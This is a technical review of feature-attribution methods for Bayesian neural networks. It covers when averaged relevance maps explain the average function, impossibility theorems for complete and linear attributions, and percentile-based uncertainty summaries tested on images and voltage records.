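Shapley values do not appear in the theorem, but the lemma covers them because they are linear and require only the function and a baseline. The absolute gradient is not linear, and its last two columns differ. Raising x1 raises one output and lowers the other by the same amount, so x1 has no effect on the average function. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this cancellation.

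The result (1, 0.5) is still useful because it shows that the sampled functions respond strongly to x1, which the linear operators do not reveal. But it does not explain the average function, which does not respond to x1 at this input.

### Averages over infinitely many networks

Bykov and colleagues say that the lemma follows trivially from linearity, which is true for a finite number of networks. But a posterior usually allows infinitely many settings of the weights, so the average is an integral, which is a limit of finite sums. A linear operator need not preserve limits. Taking the gradient is linear, for instance, but functions can come arbitrarily close to zero while their gradients do not. The function sin(1000·t)/1000 never exceeds 0.001, yet its slope at t = 0 is 1.

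The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients if almost all of the sampled functions have a gradient at x and the steepness of each f_W near x has a bound whose average over the posterior is finite. For a ReLU network, the product of the norms of its weight matrices is such a bound, where a matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

The bound has a finite average in all three settings that Bykov and colleagues use. An ensemble consists of finitely many trained networks, and dropout also produces finitely many because it switches off units at random. The Laplace approximation draws the weights from a normal distribution, whose tails are thin enough to keep the average finite. The exchange could fail for a distribution with such heavy tails that the slopes have no average.

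The proof in their appendix deals with the other half of the condition, the existence of the gradients:

1. For a given input x, let W_x be the set of weight settings for which f_W has no gradient at x.
2. If W_x has probability zero, these networks contribute nothing to the average, and the equation holds at x.
3. The only possible exceptions are the inputs for which W_x has a positive probability. Call the set of these inputs Z.
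4. Now draw x from any distribution with a bounded density, and draw W independently from the posterior. For each W, the bends of f_W take up no volume, so x lies on one of them with probability zero. The overall probability of hitting a bend is therefore zero too.
5. If Z had a positive volume, one could choose the distribution of x so that this probability was positive. Z therefore has zero volume.

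In the example with two functions, Z is the line x1 = x2. At (2, 2), backpropagation through network A returns (0, 1), and the gradient of x2 − x1 is (−1, 1), so the average of the maps is (−0.5, 1). The average function equals

½ · [ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)],

and backpropagation through a network of this form returns (0, 0.5). The two routes disagree.

A continuous posterior often removes such exceptions, because the bend is in a different place in every draw. If the first function were max(x1, x2 + b), with a normally distributed b, it would bend at (2, 2) only for b = 0, which has probability zero. But where a patch of the image is uniform, neighbouring units in a convolutional layer have equal values whatever the weights are, so the inputs to a max-pooling unit above them are tied in every draw. Images with uniform patches make up zero volume among all possible images, but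 photographs and scans with plain backgrounds are common, so "almost everywhere" can exclude inputs that users care about.

### What the theorem saves

To explain the average function directly, software has to hold all sampled networks in memory, along with the intermediate results that backpropagation needs. VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters, which take up 0.55 gigabytes at 32 bits each, so a hundred such networks need 55 gigabytes, plus memory for the intermediate results. With the theorem, the software can instead load the networks one at a time, compute each one's map and add it to a running total.

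This saves memory but not computing time, since explaining N networks takes N times as long as explaining one. With 100 networks and 50 points on the path, Integrated Gradients requires 5,000 gradients either way. The memory saving is also smaller for dropout, whose networks share one set of weights and differ only in which units are off.

A sample of 100 networks only approximates the posterior. In the example, the slope of x1 is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its average over 100 draws typically misses the true mean of 0 by about 0.1. The theorem guarantees only that the average map explains the average of the functions drawn, so this error remains.

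### Average logits and average probabilities

For a classifier, the average function depends on whether one averages logits or probabilities. Bykov and colleagues define the prediction of a Bayesian network as an average of probabilities, but researchers often compute relevance for logits. Averaging the relevance maps for the logits explains the average logit, and applying the softmax to the average logit does not give the average probability.

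Suppose the two functions in the example are logits for class 1, and class 2 always has the logit 0. The probabilities of class 1 at (3, 1) are 0.95 and 0.12, which average 0.54, whereas the average logit of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.62. The gradient of the average logit is (0, 0.5), whereas the gradient of the average probability is about (−0.03, 0.05). With probabilities, x1 counts slightly against class 1 because the first network's probability is so close to 1 that it hardly changes with x1, while the second network's probability is less extreme and changes more.

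The gradient is linear, so the lemma holds for both outputs. A user who wants to explain the Bayesian prediction itself should average the gradients of the probabilities. This option is less convenient for LRP-0, because its equivalence with gradient times input relies on ReLU units and does not extend to a softmax layer.

### Why most LRP rules fall outside

LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma propagate relevance through a particular network, and an average of functions does not specify one. Averaging the weights of two networks can produce a network that does not compute the average of their outputs. For networks A and B, averaging unit by unit gives the three hidden units the weights (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). The resulting network computes (x1 + x2)/2, the mean of the inputs, whereas the average of the two outputs is still the larger input.

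A larger network can represent the average function exactly. To build it, put network A next to a network for x2 − x1, such as ReLU(x2 − x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2), and halve all the output weights. But the compact network from the discussion of ties computes the same function with only three hidden units. For LRP-gamma with γ = 1, the choice matters:

| Route | Relevance at (3, 1) |
|---|---|
| Average of the separate maps, (2.4, 0.6) and (−2.4, 0.4) | (0, 0.5) |
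| Propagation through the side-by-side network | (0.3, 0.2) |
| Propagation through the compact network | (0, 0.5) |

In the side-by-side network, positive and negative contributions combine at the output unit, where LRP-gamma gives the positive ones extra weight. This favours max(x1, x2) over x2 − x1. Explaining the two networks separately never combines their contributions. The map for the compact network happens to agree with the average of the separate maps, but the function it computes is no reason to prefer it to the side-by-side network.

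LRP-epsilon has a similar problem. With ε = 0.1, the output unit of network A passes on 3/3.1 of its relevance, or 97%. The side-by-side network's output is only 0.5, so its output unit passes on 0.5/0.6, or 83%. The more the sampled outputs cancel, the larger the share of relevance ε removes from the explanation of their average.

These exclusions matter because Bykov and colleagues use LRP-epsilon, a composite rule and absolute gradients in much of their experimental work. One can still average the resulting maps to summarize the sample, but the theorem does not justify reading that average as an explanation of the average function.

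### Slight violations of linearity

Directly after the lemma, Bykov and colleagues remark that one can still rely on the operator formula "under a slight violation of linearity". They do not define "slight", and the main text gives no bound on the resulting error.

Suppose that each score from an operator T is within δ of the score from some linear, function-only operator, both for every sampled function and for their average. The average of T's maps then differs from T's map of the average function by at most 2δ, because the two would be equal under the linear operator and each is off by at most δ. For LRP-epsilon with a tiny ε, the linear operator could be LRP-0, and the remark is plausible as long as few units have sums close to zero. In deep networks, small losses can accumulate. If each of 16 layers passed on 97% of the relevance, only 61% would reach the input. A uniform loss would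 only rescale the map, but the actual loss varies across units and networks.

For the absolute gradient, the size of the error depends on the posterior. If a feature's slope has the same sign in every sampled network, taking absolute values before or after averaging makes no difference. Suppose instead that the slope is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If its mean is 2, the average absolute slope is 2.02, an error of about 1%. If its mean is 0, the average absolute slope is 0.80, although the absolute slope of the average function is 0. The violation is therefore serious mainly for features whose slope often differs in sign between sampled networks, and those are the features for which a researcher has most reason to sample networks.

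### Linearity as the only axiom

Linearity also has defenders outside Bayesian methods. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) keep only linearity from the axioms for Integrated Gradients. They argue that completeness and Sensitivity(b), the rule that unused features get no relevance, already leave too little freedom. If a function depends on a single feature x_j, these two axioms require that feature's score to be f(x_j) − f(x′_j), where x′ is the baseline, and all other scores to be zero.

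With linearity added, the scores of a smooth function f must have the form

∇f(x0) ⊙ (x − x′) + a remainder,

where x0 is any reference point. For operators whose scores change at most L times as much as the function does, Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the size of the remainder by L·d·M/2. Here d is the number of features, all features lie between 0 and 1, and M measures the greatest curvature of f. If f is linear, the remainder vanishes and all such methods agree. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suspect that they also inherit the weaknesses of gradient times input, such as its resemblance to an edge detector.

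The bound is not very informative for large networks. For a colour image with 150,528 features, it is about 75,000 times the product of L and M. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose to extend the result to ReLU networks by smoothing their bends and then gradually reducing the smoothing to zero. But the bends get sharper as the smoothing is reduced, so M grows without limit and the bound becomes useless.

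Their alternative starts from functions so simple that an explanation seems obvious. Each has the value 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Finite sums of these functions can approximate any continuous function, so a linear operator that assigns relevance to boxes also assigns relevance to the sums. To carry this over to the continuous function itself, they assume that the relevance converges whenever the functions converge uniformly. A classical theorem by Riesz and Markov then implies that every score is an integral,

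T_j[f](x) = ∫ f(y) dμ_{j,x}(y),

where μ_{j,x} is a signed measure that gives each possible input y a positive or negative weight. Shapley values fit this form. For two features, the score of x1 is

½·f(x1, x2) − ½·f(x′1, x2) + ½·f(x1, x′2) − ½·f(x′1, x′2),

a measure concentrated on four points.

One can exchange integrals like these with the average over a Bayesian posterior as long as the sampled functions have finite average size, with no condition on their slopes or curvature. The theorem covers a large part of the linear operators but excludes the simplest one, the gradient, because it can change sharply when the function barely changes, as the sine example shows.

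Linearity and continuity alone also permit odd explanations. In one construction by Taimeskhanov and Garreau, the relevance of x1 is the average output when x1 keeps its value and x2 varies uniformly from 0 to 1. The relevance of x2 is defined the same way, with x2 fixed and x1 varying. For max(x1, x2) at (0.9, 0.3), this gives (0.905, 0.545). The scores add up to 1.45, although the output is 0.9. If the function is simply x1, the unused feature x2 still gets a relevance of 0.5. Someone who wants to know whether a network uses a feature would need to require Sensitivity(b) again.

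### The impossibility theorem

The best-known theoretical result against linear methods is in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024). The paper shows that methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP (the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP), can fail to improve on random guessing when used to infer how a network behaves.

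In their setting, a user receives the relevance scores for one input and has to choose between two hypotheses about the network, for example that a small increase in a feature raises the output or that it lowers it. A good decision rule must choose correctly whichever hypothesis is true. If the user guesses, the probabilities of being right under each hypothesis add up to 1. According to the theorem, if the class of possible models is moderately rich, no rule based on the scores can beat this total in the worst case, which is measured on the network within each hypothesis for which the rule does worst.

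The proof exploits the fact that completeness ties the scores to the output at the baseline, which may be far from the input. One can therefore change a function far away and alter its scores without changing its behaviour nearby, or keep the scores while changing the behaviour nearby. Three small ReLU networks that depend only on x1 show both cases:

- f = x1
- g = 2·x1 − 3·ReLU(x1 − 2)
- h = x1 + 3·ReLU(2 − x1)

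Suppose x1 = 3 at the input and x1 = 0 at the baseline. All three functions return 3 at the input. At the baseline, f and g return 0, while h returns 6.

| Function | Slope at x1 = 3 | Score under completeness |
|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 3 |
| g | −1 | 3 |
| h | 1 | −3 |

Raising x1 from 3 to 3.1 raises f and lowers g, but the score is 3 for both. If a decision rule predicts "raises" with probability p when the score is 3, it is right with probability p for f and 1 − p for g, so its average accuracy over the two is 1/2, the same as guessing. Conversely, f and h are identical whenever x1 is above 2, but their scores have opposite signs.

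Bilodeau and colleagues use a distribution of baselines instead of a single one, so the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average baseline output. The construction works as long as enough baselines lie outside the neighbourhood that interests the user. The results also apply to finding spurious features and to recourse, which means telling a person what to change to get a different decision. If g were a loan applicant's credit score, a positive relevance for x1 might encourage the applicant to raise x1, which would lower the score.

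The preprint version, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), notes that researchers have also seen many explanation methods fail in practice. The paper recommends defining the task first and then running the network repeatedly on suitably changed inputs. For g, one more run with x1 = 3.1 returns 2.9 and answers the question, but a question about a whole neighbourhood in many dimensions may take many runs.

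### Which assumption causes the failure

"Linear" has a narrower meaning in this theorem than in the lemma on averages. It applies only to additive models, f(x) = f1(x1) + … + fd(xd), and requires each feature to get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. An operator that is linear in the sense of Bykov and colleagues and gives unused features no relevance meets this requirement, because the relevance of feature j is the sum of its relevances under the d functions, and only f_j contributes to that sum. The converse is false. The absolute gradient meets the requirement, since its score for feature j in an additive model depends only on f_j, but it is not linear, since the absolute gradient of a sum is generally not the sum of the absolute gradients.

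The gradient is linear in both senses, and it correctly distinguishes f from g. The theorem does not apply to it because it is not complete. The example with f, g and h does not need linearity. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that Completeness and Sensitivity(b) alone determine the scores of functions of one feature, so a nonlinear method that satisfied these two axioms would fail in the same way. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against using complete scores to predict the effect of small changes, but a weak one against linear operators or averaging gradients.

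It also doesn't make complete scores wrong. A score of 3 for g is correct because the output is 3 higher at the input than at the baseline, and x1 accounts for the whole difference. The mistake is to read the score as a statement about what would happen if x1 increased.

### A worst case over rich model classes

One can object that the theorem concerns the worst function in a rich class, while a user has one trained network. If the user knew that the network was linear, they could divide the score by the distance from the baseline to get the exact slope. The remainder bound by Taimeskhanov and Garreau extends this to functions with little curvature and few features. They similarly read the theorem as showing that a large positive score does not establish a feature's importance when the assumptions about the model are too general. The objection is fair, but it requires the user to know something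 about the network that they cannot learn from the scores.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, make this requirement precise for tabular data. They start with all the functions the network might compute, given what the user already knows and the prediction at x. The explanation excludes the functions that would have received a different explanation. They call an explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

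By this standard, gradients are not informative if the network might compute any differentiable function. Knowing the output and the slopes at one point hardly restricts the values at other points, so the functions that remain possible can still fit random labels there. SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees in general. Some explanations that don't consist of scores fail too. Counterfactual examples are uninformative for differentiable functions, and anchors (simple rules that are sufficient for a prediction) are uninformative for decision trees. The methods that fail therefore include both linear and nonlinear ones, and both complete and incomplete ones.

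Günther and colleagues also prove that gradients become informative if the function has small slopes and low curvature, and that SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees. Alternatively, the provider can make an explanation informative by guaranteeing that it is valid throughout a neighbourhood of x. They conclude that without such additional information, current local explanations are meaningless for purposes such as auditing.

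That conclusion depends on a demanding definition of "informative". At (3, 1), the gradient (1, 0) excludes every function whose output falls when x1 rises slightly. This may be all a developer wants to know, but it does not count as informative because the remaining functions are as complex as before. The result is more persuasive for an auditor, who has to judge how a system treats people whose data differ from the case explained.

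### A nonlinear alternative

Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, respond to the impossibility theorem with a method that uses only the neighbourhood of the input. It replaces the distant baseline with small random changes to the features, centred on their actual values. For each set of features, it holds the set fixed and measures the variance of the output as the other features change. A feature's score is the average change in this variance when that feature is also fixed, computed with Shapley weights.

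In a linear model with slopes w_i and independent random changes, VARSHAP gives feature i the score −w_i²·Var(X_i), where X_i is the randomly changed feature. The minus sign only means that fixing the feature reduces the variance. With a standard deviation of 0.1, x1 scores −0.01 for each of the functions f, g and h. VARSHAP thus solves half of the problem, because f and h, which behave identically near the input, now get the same score. But f and g also get the same score, although one rises and the other falls.

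Gajewski and colleagues take as an axiom of VARSHAP that upward and downward deviations of the output count equally. Together with their other conditions, this makes the square of the deviation the only possible measure, so VARSHAP cannot indicate in which direction to change a feature. They test it on synthetic patient data in which the true rule changes for one group of patients and stays the same for the others. They report that VARSHAP, unlike SHAP, is resilient to such shifts elsewhere in the data, so it can indicate which features matter near an input.

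VARSHAP is linear in the narrow sense, a property Gajewski and colleagues list, but the square makes it nonlinear as an operator. For the two equally likely functions at (3, 1), the maps are (−0.01, 0) and (−0.01, −0.01), and their average is (−0.01, −0.005). The map for the average function, x2/2, is (0, −0.0025). As with the absolute gradient, the average map shows that the sampled functions use x1 but does not explain the average function.

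### Averages as a remedy for unstable rankings

A different impossibility result gives a reason to average. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers strongly correlated features, which equally good models can rank differently by importance. Suppose x1 and x2 are nearly equal in all the data. The functions x1 and x2 then predict equally well, but their gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), rank the features in opposite orders. A single ranking for both models must reverse one of these orders, unless it ties the two features. The core proof is four lines long and does not assume linearity or a particular attribution method.

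The paper's preferred remedy is to average attributions over an ensemble of models. In the example, the average gradient is (0.5, 0.5), so the two inputs tie. Because the gradient is linear, this average is also the exact gradient of (x1 + x2)/2, a function that fits the data as well as x1 or x2 alone.

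## Experiments that apply the operator to many sampled weights

An average over an ensemble gives the centre of a set of explanations but not their spread. To study the spread, Bykov and colleagues hold the operator and the input fixed, vary the weights, and record how each feature's relevance changes.

For realistic networks, researchers cannot calculate the posterior p(W | D) exactly, where D is the training data, so they approximate it in several ways. The Laplace approximation places a normal distribution around the weights of a trained network. This distribution is wide in directions where the training loss hardly changes and narrow where it rises steeply. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) keeps switching off random units after training, so each forward pass uses a slightly different network. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting values. Each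 sampled network's relevance map for an input x is a draw from the explanation distribution, the distribution of R_W(x) when W is random.

### A correction to Equation 5

Bykov and colleagues write the explanation distribution, in their Equation 5, as

p(R | x, D) = ∫ R_W(x) p(W | D) dW.

The right-hand side is the mean relevance map. It is a list of d numbers, not a distribution. The correct form is

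p(R | x, D) = ∫ δ(R − R_W(x)) p(W | D) dW,

where the Dirac delta δ puts all the probability of a given W on the single map that W produces. Chen and colleagues express the same idea without a delta. For any set A of relevance maps,

P(R ∈ A) = ∫ 1[R_W(x) ∈ A] dq(W),

where q is the approximate posterior and the indicator 1[…] is 1 if the map belongs to A and 0 if it does not. The probability of A is thus the probability of drawing weights whose map belongs to A. In mathematics this is the push-forward of q.

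Suppose again that the output weight of the first hidden unit in network A is an uncertain number w, now uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5. The gradient at (3, 1) is (w, 1 − w). Equation 5 as printed gives (1, 0), while the correct form gives a uniform distribution on the line segment from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, −0.5). The error does not affect the experiments, because Bykov and colleagues draw W and then compute R_W(x), which samples from the correct distribution.

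### Percentile maps

A hundred maps of one image are too many to look at, so Bykov and colleagues summarize them with percentiles computed separately for each feature, a method they call UAI (Union and Intersection). The Intersection map shows the 5th percentile of each feature's relevance. If this value is positive, the feature has positive relevance in at least 95% of the draws. The Union map shows the 95th percentile, which is also high for features that have high relevance in only a small share of the draws.

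A third summary, UAI+, is meant to show how often a feature receives clearly positive relevance. The published formula gives the probability that the relevance is below a small threshold ε, but high values indicate importance in the figures, so the intended quantity must be the probability that the relevance exceeds ε. Bykov and colleagues divide all positive scores by the largest one in the whole sample before applying the threshold. They set ε to 0.05, roughly the level at which relevance becomes visible in a heatmap.

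For the gradient of network A with the uncertain weight w, the summaries are:

| Summary | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Intersection | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.10 |
| Union | 1.45 | 0.45 | 1.90 |
| UAI+ (share above ε) | 1 | 0.425 | – |

The two slopes add up to 1 in every draw, but not in the Intersection and Union maps. These maps combine values that never occur in the same draw, since x2 has its highest slope when x1 has its lowest. A percentile map is therefore usually not the map of any sampled network. The theorem on averages does not apply to percentile maps either, because a percentile is not a linear function of the scores.

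Computing percentiles over N draws requires N explanations and a sorting step, whose running time grows as d · N · log N. With MC dropout, each draw takes little more computation than an ordinary explanation. An exact percentile also requires storing all the maps, which an average does not. For 100 draws and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the maps take up about 60 megabytes. Bykov and colleagues found 100 draws sufficient for a stable result, although the 5th percentile then depends on the few lowest scores for each pixel.

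Percentiles also don't show which features go together, so Bykov and colleagues group similar maps with a clustering method called SpRAy. It shrinks the maps, links each one to its nearest neighbours and looks for groups with few links between them. For one picture of trousers, a small dropout network produced gradient maps that fell into seven clusters. The number of maps in a cluster is supposed to indicate the strength of a prediction strategy. Bykov and colleagues caution that the clusters need not correspond to separate peaks of the posterior, although they write in their introduction that the experiments revealed "multiple heterogeneous prediction strategies".

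### Digits on photographic backgrounds

The main quantitative test uses handwritten digits pasted onto randomly chosen photographs. The background contains no information about the digit, so a network that has learned the task should rely on the digit's pixels. Bykov and colleagues explained 10,000 test images, with 100 draws each, for an ensemble, a Laplace approximation and MC dropout. All three used the LRP-epsilon rule and LeNet, a small convolutional network.

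They scored the maps by AUC (area under the curve) and relevance mass accuracy. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen digit pixel has a higher score than a randomly chosen background pixel, so 0.5 is chance. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the positive relevance that lies on the digit. The baseline is the map of a single network with the mean weights. The ensemble has no baseline because the mean of its members' weights is not meaningful.

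| Map | Ensemble: AUC, mass | Laplace: AUC, mass | Dropout: AUC, mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25 |
| Baseline | – | 0.54, 0.85 | 0.53, 0.92 |
| Average | 0.50, 0.94 | 0.50, 0.85 | 0.51, 0.91 |
| Intersection | 0.16, 1.00 | 0.15, 0.78 | 0.17, 0.99 |
| Union | 0.88, 0.77 | 0.86, 0.70 | 0.86, 0.87 |
| UAI+ | 0.79, 0.90 | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.94 |

Bykov and colleagues conclude that Union covers the object best and that Intersection most reliably shows where the positive evidence is. The large gain in AUC needs careful interpretation, because the baseline's AUC is barely better than chance even though 85 to 92% of its positive relevance lies on the digit. This can happen if the digit has large positive and large negative scores while the background's scores are near zero. Ranking the pixels by signed score then puts part of the digit above the background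 and part of it below.

Percentiles can turn this spread into a high AUC. Suppose that the relevance of every pixel is normally distributed around zero, with a larger standard deviation on the digit than in the background. The average map then can't locate the digit. But the 95th percentile is 1.64 standard deviations above zero, so Union ranks every digit pixel above the background and reaches an AUC of 1, while Intersection ranks them all below it and gets 0. The two AUCs sum to 1 in this example, and the measured ones sum to between 1.01 and 1.04 in all three settings. Much of Union's advantage may therefore reflect how strongly the scores vary on the digit. The absolute relevance of the mean-weight network might perform as well as Union, but the comparison does not include it.

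Under the Laplace approximation, intersection scores 0.78 on relevance mass, lower than the baseline and the average, which both score 0.85. Its standard deviation is 0.41, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with this mean, so almost every image scored either 0 or 1. Probably the 5th percentile was not positive at any pixel in about a fifth of the images, and the evaluation counted these empty maps as 0.

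The three settings differ in training length and architecture as well as sampling method. The ensemble's members trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and the other networks for 100, and only the dropout network had dropout layers. The table is therefore more useful for comparing summaries within a setting than for comparing the posteriors.

Bykov and colleagues also applied MC dropout to a pretrained VGG-16, using a composite LRP rule and photographs of cats, llamas and lemons. For one cat, the Intersection map showed only the eyes and nose, and the Union map added the whiskers. In the standard VGG-16, dropout affects only the fully connected layers near the output, so all draws share the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that composite rules respond only partly to changes near the output of this network. The draws could therefore agree because of the shared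 layers and the rule, as well as because of certainty about the features.

### Lung tissue

The medical experiment uses 22,302 image patches from 200 patients with lung cancer, collected at the Charité hospital in Berlin. A VGG-16 with additional dropout layers learned to distinguish cancerous patches from others and classified 87% of the test patches correctly. Pathologists had marked individual cancer cells in some of the cancerous images, so Bykov and colleagues could measure how well the relevance maps located those cells.

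| Map | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.66 |
| 1st percentile | 0.60 |
| 5th percentile | 0.61 |
| 25th percentile | 0.65 |
| 50th percentile | 0.68 |
| 75th percentile | 0.70 |
| 95th percentile | 0.72 |
| 99th percentile | 0.72 |

The gain of 0.07 from the baseline to the 99th percentile is small next to the standard deviations, which are about 0.17 in every row. The improvement could still be consistent, because the standard deviations measure variation between images rather than uncertainty in the mean. Testing this would require the difference for each image and an adjustment for the similarity of patches from the same patient. The steady rise across the table adds little evidence, because all the percentiles come from the same sets of maps. The median already achieves over 40% of the gain, so the improvement does not come only from favouring high scores.

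Bykov and colleagues suggest that pathologists could use low percentiles to find the most certain evidence first and high percentiles to avoid overlooking small tumours. They expect this to speed up diagnosis, but they did not test it with pathologists.

### Watermarks

A network can reach the right answer for the wrong reason, which researchers call the Clever Hans effect after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. Earlier studies found that networks trained on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of photographs, recognized horses partly by a photographer's watermark. Other studies linked Chinese watermarks in ImageNet, a much larger collection, to the classes "carton" and "monitor".

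Bykov and colleagues used VGG-16 networks for both collections and found the watermarks in the 5th-percentile maps. This means the watermarks had positive relevance in at least 95% of the draws, so a single unusual weight setting is unlikely to have produced the finding.

They also argue that the method helps separate robust explanations from artefacts of the explanation technique. Agreement across weights is weaker evidence that an explanation is not an artefact, because an operator's systematic errors recur in every sample of weights. A rule that resembles an edge detector would highlight high-contrast lettering whatever the weights. A direct check would be to erase the watermark and measure whether the class score falls. The earlier studies make the interpretation plausible here, but on a new dataset the 5th percentile alone could not establish that the network relies on a watermark.

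### The uncertainty-aware operator

Chen and colleagues place these summaries in a common framework. Their uncertainty-aware relevance attribution operator, or UA-RAO, has the form

U_Φ(x) = Φ(distribution of R_W(x)),

where Φ is any rule for summarizing a distribution of maps. Despite its name, it is not a relevance attribution operator in the sense of Definition 2.1, because it acts on the scores from all the networks and not on one network's function.

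Their summaries include the mean, variance and percentiles of each feature's relevance. The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation by the absolute mean plus a small constant, so it measures disagreement relative to the size of the score. Two further summaries return sets of features, based on the share of draws in which each feature's relevance exceeds a threshold δ. The union-type set contains every feature whose share reaches a low level, and the intersection-type set contains only those whose share is close to 1. This share corresponds to UAI+ with the direction of its inequality corrected. Chen and colleagues also fix the class before comparing draws.

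The framework has to account for two errors: the sample is finite, and the approximate posterior q differs from the true one. The first shrinks as the number of draws grows. For the second, the May 2026 version of the paper gives the bound

|E_p[γ(R)] − E_q[γ(R)]| ≤ L · W₁(p, q),

where p is the true posterior and γ is a quantity that changes no faster than the map itself, such as the score of one feature. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant L limits how much the map can change per unit of change in the weights. An operator with such a limit is Lipschitz continuous in the weights.

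For network A with the uncertain weight w, the map (w, 1 − w) changes by √2 times the change in w. If q places w 0.1 too high throughout, the error bound is 0.14, and the actual error in the mean score of x1 is 0.1.

Many operators have no finite L. The gradient of max(x1, x2 + b) at (2, 2) is (1, 0) for negative b and (0, 1) for positive b, so an arbitrarily small change in b can change the map completely. Grad-CAM, one of the three operators in the experiments, also uses gradients, and its map can jump between linear pieces. The bound therefore does not follow from the May version's argument that Grad-CAM meets the condition almost everywhere because it is Lipschitz on each piece.

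The revised version drops the global Lipschitz assumption and requires only that the operator be measurable. It compares the distributions of relevance maps directly and separates the bias due to the approximate posterior from the error due to a finite sample. Another bound, for small changes, includes a term for the chance of crossing a boundary, as when b changes sign. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) also separates bias from sampling error, for occlusion maps of a classifier that needs no retraining. More draws reduce the sampling error but not the bias, which is hard to quantify because the true posterior is unknown.

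### Voltage disturbances

Chen and colleagues tested the framework on 7,500 synthetic voltage records with 15 types of disturbance, such as sags (temporary falls in voltage) and swells (temporary rises). Since they generated the signals, they knew which time steps each disturbance affected. Their main operator was occlusion, with a sliding window of 60 time steps and absolute scores. They used five networks for the ensemble and 20 weight samples each for the Laplace approximation and MC dropout.

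Besides relevance mass, they measured intersection over union (IoU). For a disturbance lasting L time steps, they selected the L highest-scoring steps, then divided the number of selected steps inside the disturbance by the number of steps that were either selected or inside the disturbance. The last column of the table averages the published per-class scores over the seven types on which the methods differ noticeably.

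| Mean occlusion map | Accuracy | Relevance mass | IoU, 15 classes | IoU, 7 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.977 | 0.613 | 0.651 | 0.257 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.981 | 0.601 | 0.671 | 0.299 |
| Laplace | 0.977 | 0.610 | 0.652 | 0.257 |
| MC dropout | 0.977 | 0.618 | 0.649 | 0.252 |

The other eight types affect almost the whole record, and every method scores about 0.997 on them. If a disturbance fills 99.8% of the record, even the worst selection of that length has an IoU of 0.996. The revised version therefore also reports results for the seven harder types, where the ensemble's advantage is 0.042. More than half of the net gain comes from swells, whose score rises from 0.62 to 0.77. The ensemble does worse than the single network on interruptions and oscillatory transients, and its relevance mass is lower overall. Averaging over weights noticeably improved localization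 only for the ensemble, and only on one measure and for some disturbances.

The choice of operator mattered more than the choice of posterior. With the ensemble, LIME had the highest relevance mass, 0.748, followed by Grad-CAM with 0.719 and occlusion with 0.601. Occlusion had the highest IoU over all 15 classes, 0.671, compared with 0.637 for LIME and 0.623 for Grad-CAM. Even occlusion located very short events poorly, with an IoU of 0.12 for spikes and 0.02 for notches, because a window of 60 steps blurs an event that lasts only a few.

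Among the summaries, the mean had the best IoU overall, and the 5% quantile had the highest relevance mass, 0.623. But with five networks, the 5% quantile is just the lowest score and the 95% quantile the highest. On average, about one in six further networks would score below that lowest score, so the "5%" label is more precise than the sample supports.

For some disturbances, disagreement between the sampled networks was informative. For interruptions, the coefficient of variation reached an IoU of 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the mean map. Chen and colleagues explain that the networks respond inconsistently to the abrupt edges of an interruption. For spikes, the 95% quantile did best, with 0.21 against 0.12 for the mean. A user would have to know the type of disturbance to choose the best summary, and the experiment does not test a rule for choosing in advance.

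The revised version also tests whether the range of sampled scores covers new draws. For the ensemble, it leaves out one network and checks whether that network's score lies between the lowest and highest scores of the other four. This happened in 60.1% of cases, against an expected 60%. The result doesn't measure the ensemble's quality, because exactly three of any five different numbers lie between the lowest and highest of the others. For the Laplace approximation, a nominal 90% band covered 81.7% of held-out draws, slightly below the 83.1% expected for a finite sample. Chen and colleagues note that these tests compare a method with its own draws, not with the true posterior.

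### Localization scores as evidence

The scores in these experiments all compare a map with a region chosen independently of the network. They can reveal when a map is mostly noise, especially if nothing outside the region helps with the task, as with digits on random backgrounds. They also show practical differences, such as how a wide occlusion window blurs short events.

However, a network may ignore part of the object or use something outside it. Zhang and colleagues found that one network used only one of two informative objects, so a faithful map would have missed half of the expected region. In the watermark images, a map that correctly marks the watermark would score badly if the horse were the target region.

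A rule can also score well without explaining anything. For the voltage records, a rule could score each time step by its distance from an undisturbed sine wave. This rule satisfies Definition 2.1 and would locate most disturbances almost perfectly. But it would give the same map for every weight setting, including random ones, so its explanation distribution would have no spread.

The fixed region makes it especially hard to judge spread. If two sampled networks use different parts of the signal, their maps should differ, but the score compares both with the same region and counts the difference as an error in at least one of them. Bykov and colleagues chose localization partly because tests that remove features assume one network with one explanation. One could still run such a test on each sampled network, removing the features that rank highest in its map and measuring the change in its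 output. This would test the operator but not the percentile maps, which generally don't match any one network's map.
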